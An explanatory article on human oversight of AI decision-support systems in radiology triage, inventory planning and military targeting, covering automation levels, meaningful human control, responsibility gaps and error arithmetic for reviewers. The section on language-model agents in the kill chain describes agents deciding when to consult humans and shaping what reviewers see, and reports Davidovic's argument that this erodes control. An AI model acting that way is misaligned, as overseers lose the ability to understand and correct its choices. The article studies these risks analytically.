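# AI systems that sort and rank before people decide: human oversight in medicine, supply chains and military targeting

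## How AI systems come to stand before a human decision

A decision-support system is software that informs or proposes a decision that a person formally makes. Hospitals use such systems to bring urgent scans forward, manufacturers use them to plan stock, and armed forces use them to find and rank targets. The software works in much the same way in all three settings. It collects and combines data from many sources, ranks the cases and proposes an action. A reviewer (the doctor, planner or officer) then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.

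The human reviewer keeps formal authority over the decision. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools can turn work of hours or days into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, opens by quoting him. Both claims can be true while the reviewer has little control, because software selects the case, ranks it and attaches some of the evidence before the reviewer sees it. Writers on the subject reserve the term "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard, which requires real influence over the outcome and responsibility for it, beyond formal approval.

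### The orchestration layer

An orchestration layer is software that connects data sources and AI models, runs the models in order and gives the person deciding one ranked or summarised result. According to *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (Hughes, 2026), the layer used in radiology sits between the image-reading algorithms and the hospital's image archive, and hospitals buy it largely to avoid a separate integration, contract and security review for every algorithm. The military counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which is the US military's main platform for combining intelligence and preparing targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems.

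A single predictive model only takes an input, such as one scan, and returns an output, such as the probability of a bleed. Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Systems in Radiology*, similarly distinguish a single call to a large language model from workflows that chain several calls, and from systems in which a central agent divides a task among other agents. The difference matters to a reviewer, who may see only the final result, because each output in a chain becomes the next step's input and an early mistake can carry through to the end. Bluethgen and colleagues list this problem as "error cascades".

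Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have had a mode since the 1980s in which they automatically engage incoming missiles and aircraft. An orchestration layer for targeting may prepare everything up to the attack, but a person still has to order the attack. A chatbot's user decides what to ask and when, whereas an orchestration layer can run whenever new data arrive and present the reviewer with a question that none of its users had asked. Real products mix these types. Maven, for example, includes language-model assistants that analysts can query.

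### Four stages of automation

The usual framework for describing such systems is older than any of them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what a machine can take over from a person into four stages:

- acquiring information: sensing, collecting and sorting the raw data;
- analysing information: combining data, drawing inferences and making predictions;
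- selecting a decision: choosing among possible actions;
- acting: carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper described the automation of decision selection on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

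Rules and public statements about human oversight tend to concentrate on selecting and acting, where a person's approval is easy to see. A system can shape a decision without reaching either stage. Suppose software takes in 200 intelligence reports and displays the 20 it scores as most relevant. The officer chooses freely, without a recommendation, but only among conclusions that those 20 reports support. Analysis can narrow the choice too. If three sources point to a hostile vehicle and a fourth contradicts them, a single confidence score hides the disagreement that a careful officer would most want to examine. Some narrowing is unavoidable, since no one can read everything, and a good filter may leave the officer better informed than a hurried search would. But the officer may not be able to tell from the screen whether the filter is good, because a bad one can produce results that look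 just as tidy.

Under CSET's definition of military decision support, much of the work lies outside the moment of decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed it after finding no agreed definition in the literature. To qualify, a system must perform all six of the functions they list.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps a knowledge base up to date | Sensor reports, imagery, weather, readiness data, social media feeds |
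| Generate | Produces information to suit one user's role | For an officer directing artillery: likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A screen for one watch officer's assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | After human approval, Maven sends target information and fire orders to artillery units |
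| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, in whole or part | Summaries that respect classification and each recipient's need to know |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | A link between Maven and the Army's artillery command software |

The six do not include making the decision. Ingesting corresponds to acquiring information, and automating to acting. Generating covers analysis, and it extends into selection when the software suggests which unit should engage. Sharing has no counterpart in the 2000 model, which concerns one operator and one machine. Sharing prevents the conflicting versions that result when headquarters keep separate spreadsheets. But it also means that a wrong entry can reach every headquarters at once, and that a second officer who checks it may be consulting the same record.

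### A scan moves up the worklist

A stroke can come from a blocked artery or from bleeding. Hospitals usually look for a blocked large artery with CT angiography, which uses an injected dye, and for bleeding around the brain with a plain CT. In the standard model of a reading queue without AI, a radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival. A hospital might then install a triage tool for blocked arteries.

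The tool first checks each scan's image type and body part and processes only the scans that fit, which excludes plain CTs. It looks only for blocked arteries. The radiologist does not see this filtering. The tool then labels each remaining scan positive or negative and flags the positive ones for the radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines software in this category as providing no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. The radiologist is therefore not told what in the image triggered a flag, or how close an unflagged scan came to getting one.

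Next, the flagged scan moves up the list. A hospital that uses several tools needs a rule for ordering their flags, and no universal standard exists. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled two such rules. One puts all flagged scans at the front in order of arrival, and the other ranks them by how urgent the suspected condition is. Someone has to choose the rule before any particular patient arrives, and the radiologist who opens the top scan sees only the resulting order.

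At that point the radiologist has the complete images and can disagree with the flag, so the judgement on this patient remains largely intact. The tool may have a greater effect on other patients, such as one with bleeding around the brain whose plain CT no tool examines. In simulations of brain imaging, Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA found that triage tools considerably shortened the wait for their target conditions but could substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent ones. They modelled a single radiologist to estimate the largest possible time savings and delays, so a department with several should expect smaller effects. In practice, even the benefit is less certain. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) notes conflicting results on whether triage speeds up reports for patients with a clot in the lung.

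Some products flag scans without reordering the queue or removing anything from it. One, according to a clearance document on the Innolitics website, is a tool from Lunit that flags chest X-rays with suspected fluid or air around the lung. The radiologist then decides whether to read the flagged scan first, a choice that automatic reordering takes away.

### A planner receives a replenishment proposal

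*From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) describes a consumer goods maker that refills one warehouse from another. The approved plan is stable, and projected service levels (the share of demand the firm expects to meet) exceed the 95% target. Five days into the month, a monitoring agent, which serves as the orchestration layer, detects orders in the East region running more than 5% above plan. From this, signs of a competitor's shortage and an unplanned promotion, it estimates a more than 80% chance of missing the service target within two weeks. The planner has seen none of this yet. The system alerts planners only when a performance target is at risk, so they never learn of deviations that the agent classifies as harmless.

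The monitoring agent then calls a forecasting agent, which raises the forecast for the East region without regenerating the others. A simulation agent projects that the East warehouse will run out within 14 days and that service will fall from 96% to just over 80%. It also finds excess stock at a central warehouse. An optimisation agent compares speeding up production, transferring 1,000 units from the central warehouse, and doing nothing. It selects the transfer.

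The planner then receives an alert showing what has changed, what will happen without action and what the system recommends, with costs, effects on service and confidence levels. The alert omits the raw data by design. The article presents this as an advantage, and for a planner with hundreds of products it may well be one. The recommendation is weakest where it calls 1,000 units at the central warehouse "excess". Whether the warehouse can spare them depends on demand elsewhere, but the system updated only the part of the forecast affected by the anomaly. To check this, a planner would have to think of the question unprompted and go back to the data. The article names no company and gives only projected results, so the case illustrates a design but is not evidence that planners do better with it.

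Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a similar arrangement for artillery ammunition. Maven would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. The draft would rely partly on units' stock reports, which are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Unless the display showed that the quantities were uncertain, they would look firm to the commander.

### A site becomes a nominated target

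Staff nominate a target by proposing it for a headquarters' strike list. Maven now handles part of the process that turns raw data into entries on that list. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes much of this process using public demonstrations and company documents.

1. Maven fuses drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. The analyst sees the map, which omits whatever the sensors did not cover.
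2. Computer-vision models find objects in the imagery and put a yellow box around each. An analyst validates the labels. The box draws attention to what the model found, and an object that the model missed has no box to prompt a second look.
3. Staff develop the site as a target, nominate it and give it a priority. In the planning of air strikes this stage takes about 24 hours and ends in a document called the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List. An officer reading down the list sees entries in order. The evidence behind each, and the doubts of whoever assembled it, lie further back.
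4. For a chosen target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The user orders the strike. In the Army's version Maven then passes the target information and fire orders to the artillery units.

Step 4 compares ways to strike by time, distance and fuel, which do not show whether the building in the yellow box is what its label states. Maven also shows information about civilian populations in the same interface, which an officer can use to help check the label, but the ranking does not require that check.

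The older process also had gaps. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without any analyst ever watching the footage. Air planners have built their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that an officer with an outdated copy could strike a site that colleagues had since moved to the no-strike list. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Those transfers took time and could introduce copying errors, but they also meant that more people saw each detection and might have noticed that something was wrong.

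### In the loop, on the loop, and the outcomes of advice

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, which is level 5 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervisor stops it, as at level 6. Hughes adds a third arrangement, off the loop, citing ChestLink, software that clears 40 to 80% of chest X-rays at the sites that use it and involves a radiologist only when it signals uncertainty.

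People use the terms inconsistently. Supply Chain Management Review calls its system "on the loop" although planners must approve the transfer, which puts them in the loop by the definition above. Part of the confusion comes from applying one label to a whole system when its steps differ. Hughes counts the ordering of a worklist, which takes effect without a person's approval, as on the loop, but in the same department a radiologist may sign every report before the diagnosis is issued.

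Whatever the arrangement, a piece of advice is right or wrong and the reviewer follows or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Reviewer discards a correct answer |
| Advice is wrong | Error of commission | Reviewer catches the system's mistake |

When there are more than two options, a reviewer who catches a mistake may still replace it with another wrong answer.

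Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms a yellow box that labels a school bus as a missile launcher. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a planner overlooks a shortage that the monitoring agent failed to detect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a related habit among officers, who may check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. One rejected recommendation does not establish aversion, since the reviewer may have had information that the system lacked.

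Neither fault can be detected from the rate of agreement between reviewers and a system alone. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a reviewer who accepts exactly those 90 proposals and rejects the 10 wrong ones has an override rate of 10%. A reviewer who pays no attention and accepts 90 proposals at random has the same override rate, but accepts on average 81 right proposals and 9 wrong ones.

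## What makes human control meaningful

An inattentive reviewer still counts as a human in the loop. The phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to name what an attentive reviewer has and an inattentive one lacks. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British government told parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaign group Article 36, objected that this promise was too vague. Someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so even a weapon that chose its own targets could count as being under human control. A defence ministry document had already called such a weapon "only a small technical step" beyond existing drones.

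Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack and set three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information, including why a person or system has suggested a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A click on "approve" meets the requirement for action, but Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The requirement for information is harder to meet, since a yellow box or a position on a list gives no reasons.

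In April 2016 the group's managing partner presented its thinking to government experts in Geneva in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016). The phrase had come into use before its meaning was settled. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that control might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A general who decides where to deploy a targeting platform controls the system in one sense, but may have no influence on any single target nomination.

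### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe agoraphobic who sees someone in danger outside but cannot leave the house to help fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both ideas to whole arrangements of people, software and procedures, and derived two necessary conditions for control.

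The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual. Take a method for reporting whether children are present at a target. It tracks their presence if two statements hold:

- if there were no children, the method would not report any;
- if there were children, the method would report them.

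A good record does not guarantee that a system tracks the relevant facts or human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. Tracking also requires the right response. If a commander would call off a strike because children were present, detecting children must be able to stop the strike.

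The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both the system's capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders alone are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. The condition fails because nobody in either group understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its effects.

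Neither condition requires a person close to the moment of action. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink, and people who acted months before can likewise have control over a system. Control also does not make an outcome good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because they are in control of the weapon.

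In the radiology example, the worklist should put the most urgent patient first. The triage tool would probably flag a blocked artery on a CT angiogram and move the scan up, but it does not analyze plain CTs, so one that showed a bleed would keep its place in the list. The list therefore tracks the urgency of only one condition, although the radiologist's diagnosis, made from the full images, can still track the facts about each patient. Tracing is also feasible, because the department head who chose the tool can learn what it excludes and is already accountable for the department.

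It is less clear that the planner has meaningful control. The proposal to transfer 1,000 units should change if another region is about to need them, but the system updated only the East region's forecast. The test includes the planner's own check, so whether the arrangement as a whole tracks that need depends on the planner. The planner also expects to be blamed for a shortage but may not know how the simulation treats other regions. The engineers who do know may never hear of the shortage.

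Suppose a building on the officer's target list has become a school. The ranking of aircraft would stay the same. The arrangement tracks the change only if an imagery model, an analyst or the officer would notice it and take the building off the list. The officer certainly expects to answer for the strike, but understanding the system is harder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed six matters a general must weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including how well its software resists tampering. They doubt that commanders could assess all six in practice.

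The account leaves much to judgement, as its creators accept. It does not specify how reliable a system must be, or whose reasons count when a hospital's managers and doctors disagree. It is useful mostly because it turns a vague question about control into specific questions about what would have happened if the facts had been different.

### The argument from selection and framing

A more pessimistic line of thought holds that control has gone before the reviewer sees anything. Set out in steps, it runs:

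1. Whoever selects and frames the options shapes the choice.
2. When an orchestration layer prepares a decision, software does the selecting and framing.
3. The reviewer cannot see what the software left out.
4. A person controls an outcome only if that person's judgement helps to explain it.
5. So a reviewer who approves a prepared option does not control the outcome.

Few people would deny premise 1. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how software settles what a decision is about, for example by replacing need with a predicted cost or merit with a score. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) says that early military systems have already narrowed the options officers perceive before any review begins, but gives no data. Shaping a choice can also help the person who makes it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential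 Decisions* (2025) describes a system that offers people only a subset of the possible actions, based on an AI agent's estimate of each action's value. A filter that removes options reviewers would have rejected for their own reasons makes the arrangement track those reasons better. However, *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which restricting an overseer's options may improve safety but weaken the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer.

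Premise 2 leaves out the people who configure the software by choosing its data sources, alert threshold and ranking rule. If a hospital committee decided that suspected strokes go first, the committee framed the radiologist's choice in advance.

"Cannot see" in premise 3 is too strong, because unflagged scans stay in the queue and a planner can go back to the raw data. In the experiment for *Don't blame me*, the options that a simulated AI classed as unsafe remained on the screen, greyed out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check feasible. But a log of discarded reports does not cover what no sensor recorded, and an officer with 180 discarded reports will not read them all. A more accurate premise is that reviewers will not see what is missing unless they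 have the time and a reason to look. The conclusion then depends on workload and screen design, which researchers can measure.

Premise 4 comes from *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026). Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, offers an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. Davidovic argues that the officer's selection of the evidence explains the error, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

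The analogy is persuasive, but an outcome can have more than one explanation. If the prosecutor never asked about an alibi, that omission also helps explain the charge. The argument therefore shows that approval is not enough for control, but reviewers may still have control if they can question the selection and have time to do so.

### What changes when software does the filtering

Commanders have always made decisions from summaries by their staff, and consultants from cases that junior doctors present. Generals still control their armies, so filtering by others does not by itself destroy control. Delegation to machines is also old. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, traces it from the Norden bombsight, a mechanical aid that calculated when to release a bomb, to guided bombs for which the operator only enters coordinates.

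A commander can ask staff officers what they left out, and they may remember a doubt that never reached the briefing. A language model will also answer, but it generates a new answer that may not describe what produced the selection. Staff officers can also lose their posts over a bad omission, and the police officer in Davidovic's example can be disciplined. When software omits something, there may be no single person responsible. Annett and Giordano add that older procedures forced people to pause and reflect because they were slow.

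Software has some advantages over human staff as a filter. A hospital can run a triage tool on thousands of old scans and count what it missed, which it cannot do with a junior doctor. Engineers can store every report the software discards. Human staff get tired and sometimes keep bad news from their superiors. A filter that an institution has tested and logged may well be easier to control than human staff, but an untested one bought from a vendor probably is not.

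### Language-model agents in the kill chain

Davidovic's main thesis is that agents built on large language models take over initiative and interpretation in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Earlier systems request human input at points their designers fixed, whereas an agent can determine when to request it. If an agent is uncertain about a vehicle, it might send another drone, or it might proceed with less confidence than usual because of a stored record that tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle.

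When a commander says in plain words that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks which one, an AI agent has to interpret the request and work out which of many conflicting feeds are relevant. It also breaks orders into smaller goals and reorders those goals as events unfold. Because its memory of earlier engagements affects how it interprets new data, two situations that look the same to an officer can lead to different results. The officer may not be able to tell whether the agent had relevant extra information or made a mistake.

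Davidovic infers that neither the commander's intent nor the developers' would explain why one target reached the screen and another did not. She writes in a summary of the paper that the person who approves the strike is "reasoning over a reality the machine already constructed". She thinks human monitors would not solve the problem, because they would need further AI tools to keep up and would end up judging whether the agents were performing normally rather than whether a building is a lawful target. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data for lethal decisions now or in the foreseeable future. Since she considers a ban unrealistic, she asks governments to stop relying on human approval as a central safeguard, to develop new testing methods and to limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

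The paper is a conceptual argument and partly a forecast. Its main example is Lattice, a platform from the defence company Anduril that combines sensor data. Davidovic notes that no public evidence shows a language model at Lattice's core, but she cites the US military's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic's argument is weakest on initiative. She holds that even a written rule about when to consult a person would pass through the language model's interpretation, but this is true only of some designs. Whatever the model produces, ordinary code outside it can block a nomination until an analyst has opened the original imagery. Davidovic herself recommends that the orchestration layer include parts that no language model interprets, and if such parts work, people recover some of the initiative. Interpretation is harder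 to recover, because the code can make an analyst open an image but will not lead the analyst to a report that the agent wrongly treated as irrelevant.

### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, also thinks last-minute approval is a poor safeguard. He would place control mainly with the people who design the system and set its limits. He describes a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers judge each van by its movements, its timing and whatever looks out of place. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

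Any rule for deciding which vans are threats trades missed threats against attacks on harmless people. Suppose 1,000 vans pass and 10 carry explosives. A loose rule flags 9 of the 10 along with 90 harmless vans, and a strict rule flags 6 along with 14 harmless ones. Choosing between the rules is a matter of doctrine, law and politics, and Santoro argues that commanders should do it beforehand. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, rather than second-guess individual decisions. In reply to the objection that combat is too novel for any model, he argues that novelty also handicaps a hurried human.

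Kahn supports the general point with an example from aircraft carriers. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without them. But a launch is a repeatable manoeuvre that engineers can test many times, and everyone agrees that it succeeds if the aircraft flies.

Santoro is right about the trade-off, but choosing a rule does not establish what is in a particular van. Even under the strict rule, 14 of the 20 flagged vans are harmless. A soldier who has just heard by radio that one of them belongs to a bakery has information the rule does not use. Santoro's case is strongest for an operator who has seconds to decide and no more information than the system. Planned air strikes leave more time for checking. The reply about novelty shows only that people and models may both fail. A person who finds a situation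 strange can at least hold fire. A model can do so only if its designers provided for it and it detects that the situation is unusual. Article 36 raised a deeper objection in 2013: the law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and no formula fixes the point at which the harm becomes excessive.

Lawyers and philosophers had this dispute before language-model agents existed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Mark Roorda, who held that following NATO's targeting procedures preserves control even if nobody intervenes at the moment of attack, with Peter Asaro, who required a human decision close to each attack. They agree with Roorda that people can keep control through decisions made well before an attack, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders enough understanding. Davidovic's argument raises another difficulty, because the more an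 agent replans from its own memory, the less its designers' settings explain what it does. Control through design is therefore most credible for tools with fixed behaviour, such as triage software, while control at the moment of decision is most credible when the reviewer has time and independent information.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

If nobody had adequate control over a system, it is hard to say who should answer for the harm it caused. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies how the machine will behave. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither party can predict its behaviour, so neither can fairly be blamed. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. In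 a footnote, Matthias ruled out having an expert verify every diagnosis, because the program was meant for places without an expert. Many hospitals now use AI alongside experts who could verify its diagnoses, but this works only to the extent that the experts really check.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argued that no one could fairly be held responsible. The programmers could not predict the weapon's choice and may have warned of the risk, the commander did not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too immature to bear the blame themselves. He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

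Sparrow saw that a version of the responsibility gap remains when a person makes the final decision. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the resulting death. The gap is narrower than with an autonomous weapon, because the pilot still makes a choice and may have other evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that better design and training can close it. Santoro points out that military justice already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and would extend those distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. Under such rules, someone can always be blamed, but that person may not have had enough control to deserve it. Sparrow warned that holding the commander responsible by default risks injustice to the commander.

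*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this injustice after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that they should have left running. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

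Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber faced no charges, as IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* reports, and federal investigators named the inattention of the driver, who had been on the phone, as the main cause. An operator in a moral crumple zone can therefore be truly at fault, but it is unfair that the operator carries so much of the blame compared with the people who designed the job and disabled the emergency braking.

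The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is a counterexample from medicine. In the 1980s a software error caused it to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public, and because the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain. A radiologist, planner or officer who approves an AI system's proposal has less protection from blame. Each has a screen and usually some means of checking, so an investigator can point to something they might have noticed. An officer who approves a strike on a mislabelled building formally had access to the imagery and knew that the decision would be recorded under their name. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether they also understood how the label came about, as the tracing condition requires.

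## What simple models predict about human review

Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends partly on how many of a system's mistakes a person in that job could have caught. A little arithmetic gives a first idea. Suppose a system makes a series of proposals and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. Four quantities describe what happens:

- *N* is the number of proposals;
- *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong;
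- *d* is the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong proposal;
- *r* is the probability that the reviewer rejects a right one.

Suppose the system makes N proposals and a share w of them are wrong. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong proposals and approves the rest, which results in N·w·(1−d) errors of commission. The reviewer also rejects a share r of the N·(1−w) right proposals, or N·(1−w)·r in total.

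The table compares two hypothetical systems that each make 1,000 proposals, one wrong 5% of the time and the other 0.5% of the time. In both cases, the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong proposals and rejects 5% of the right ones.

| | w = 5% | w = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 20 | 2 |
| Right proposals rejected | about 48 | about 50 |

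The reviewer rejects about the same number of correct proposals with either system, because nearly all the proposals are correct in both cases. But about 39% of the reviewer's rejections are justified with the weaker system, and fewer than 6% with the better one. A manager who saw only the rejections might conclude that the reviewer had become obstructive, although the reviewer's behaviour had not changed.

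Suppose that catching a wrong proposal always leads to the right result and that rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong result. Review then prevents more mistakes than it causes only if w·d is greater than (1−w)·r. For this reviewer, the two are equal when the system is wrong about 7.7% of the time. If the system is wrong less often than that, the reviewer adds mistakes overall.

Wrong approvals and wrong rejections are rarely equally bad, though. At w = 5%, review is worthwhile if approving a wrong proposal is at least 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. At w = 0.5%, it has to be about 17 times as bad. Approving a strike on a school easily meets that test, but approving an unnecessary transfer of stock may not. Rejection also does less harm when it only sends the proposal back for a second check.

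A better system may not reduce the number of approved mistakes if people use it to do more. If the system with w = 0.5% produces 10,000 proposals instead of 1,000, the same reviewer approves 20 wrong ones, as many as with the weaker system.

### Missing cases, shared records and review time

The model covers only what the system proposes. Suppose 60 cases need urgent attention and the system lists 50 of them. A reviewer who sees only the list will miss the other ten, even if d is 100%. These are errors of omission. An institution can have someone check a random sample of the unlisted cases, but rare omissions are hard to find that way. If the ten are among 10,000 unlisted cases, a sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of including any of them. Radiologists can catch omissions more easily than most reviewers because they eventually read the unflagged scans too.

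The second limit is that the reviewer may rely on the same evidence as the system. If an outdated database still lists a school as a barracks, and both the system and the officer use that database, d is close to zero for that error. If 20 of the 50 wrong proposals come from such shared records, the reviewer approves all 20 and misses 40% of the other 30. That makes 32 wrong approvals, compared with 20 if the reviewer missed 40% of all 50. A second reviewer with the same skill and the same database would reduce the 32 only to about 25. With independent evidence for every case, two reviewers would let through 8.

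*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where human and machine judgements may be correlated because both draw on the same literature and datasets. By contrast, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups combining people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone because the two made different errors that cancelled out. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it uses different evidence or a different way of reasoning.

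The third limit is time. Average review time per case is the number of reviewer hours divided by the number of cases. Three officers who each work eight hours can give 120 proposals 12 minutes each. If faster software raises the number of proposals to 1,000, they have about 86 seconds for each, and keeping the 12 minutes would take 25 officers. A headquarters can spend more time on dangerous proposals and less on routine ones, but then a person or a system has to sort the proposals by danger first.

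How much d falls as time shrinks depends on how hard a proposal is to check. In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people had only a single task, typically in diagnosis and where checking the advice was complex. They concluded that the bias seems to be associated with the mental load of the decision. Eighty-six seconds may be plenty to check a duplicate order but far too little to infer a building's use from several days of video.

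### How the denominator changes the rate

Using the model requires a value for d, but published rates of automation bias often measure something else. In a hypothetical experiment, a reviewer answers 200 yes-or-no questions, each once before seeing the system's advice and once after. The advice is wrong in 20 cases. The reviewer's first answer is right in 12 of these and wrong in 8. After seeing the advice, the reviewer gives up 6 of the 12 right answers and keeps all 8 wrong ones, which the advice appeared to confirm.

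| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up, out of all cases | 6 ÷ 200 | 3% |
| Right answers given up, out of cases with wrong advice | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| Right answers given up, out of cases with wrong advice where the reviewer was first right | 6 ÷ 12 | 50% |
| Wrong final answers, out of cases with wrong advice | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |

All four rates describe the same person on the same day. The 3% depends heavily on the system's accuracy, and would fall to 0.15% if the advice were wrong in only 0.5% of cases and the reviewer behaved the same way. The 50% is the closest measure of how easily wrong advice overturns a sound judgement. The model needs the 70%, because it equals 1−d, but this figure exaggerates the system's influence because the reviewer had already made 8 of the 14 mistakes unaided. *Explain To Decide* (2023) calls it ethically vital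 to know whether the advice misled someone or the person would have failed anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly warns that a person may agree with an AI's output only by coincidence.

Published figures differ in this way. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians changed a correct decision to follow wrong advice in 6% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment whose rates look far larger because they count only the cases with wrong advice. In the experiment's main set, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than either value of w above. Lyell and Coiera found "large discrepancies" in how studies report automation bias, and few studies that tested it statistically against a control condition.

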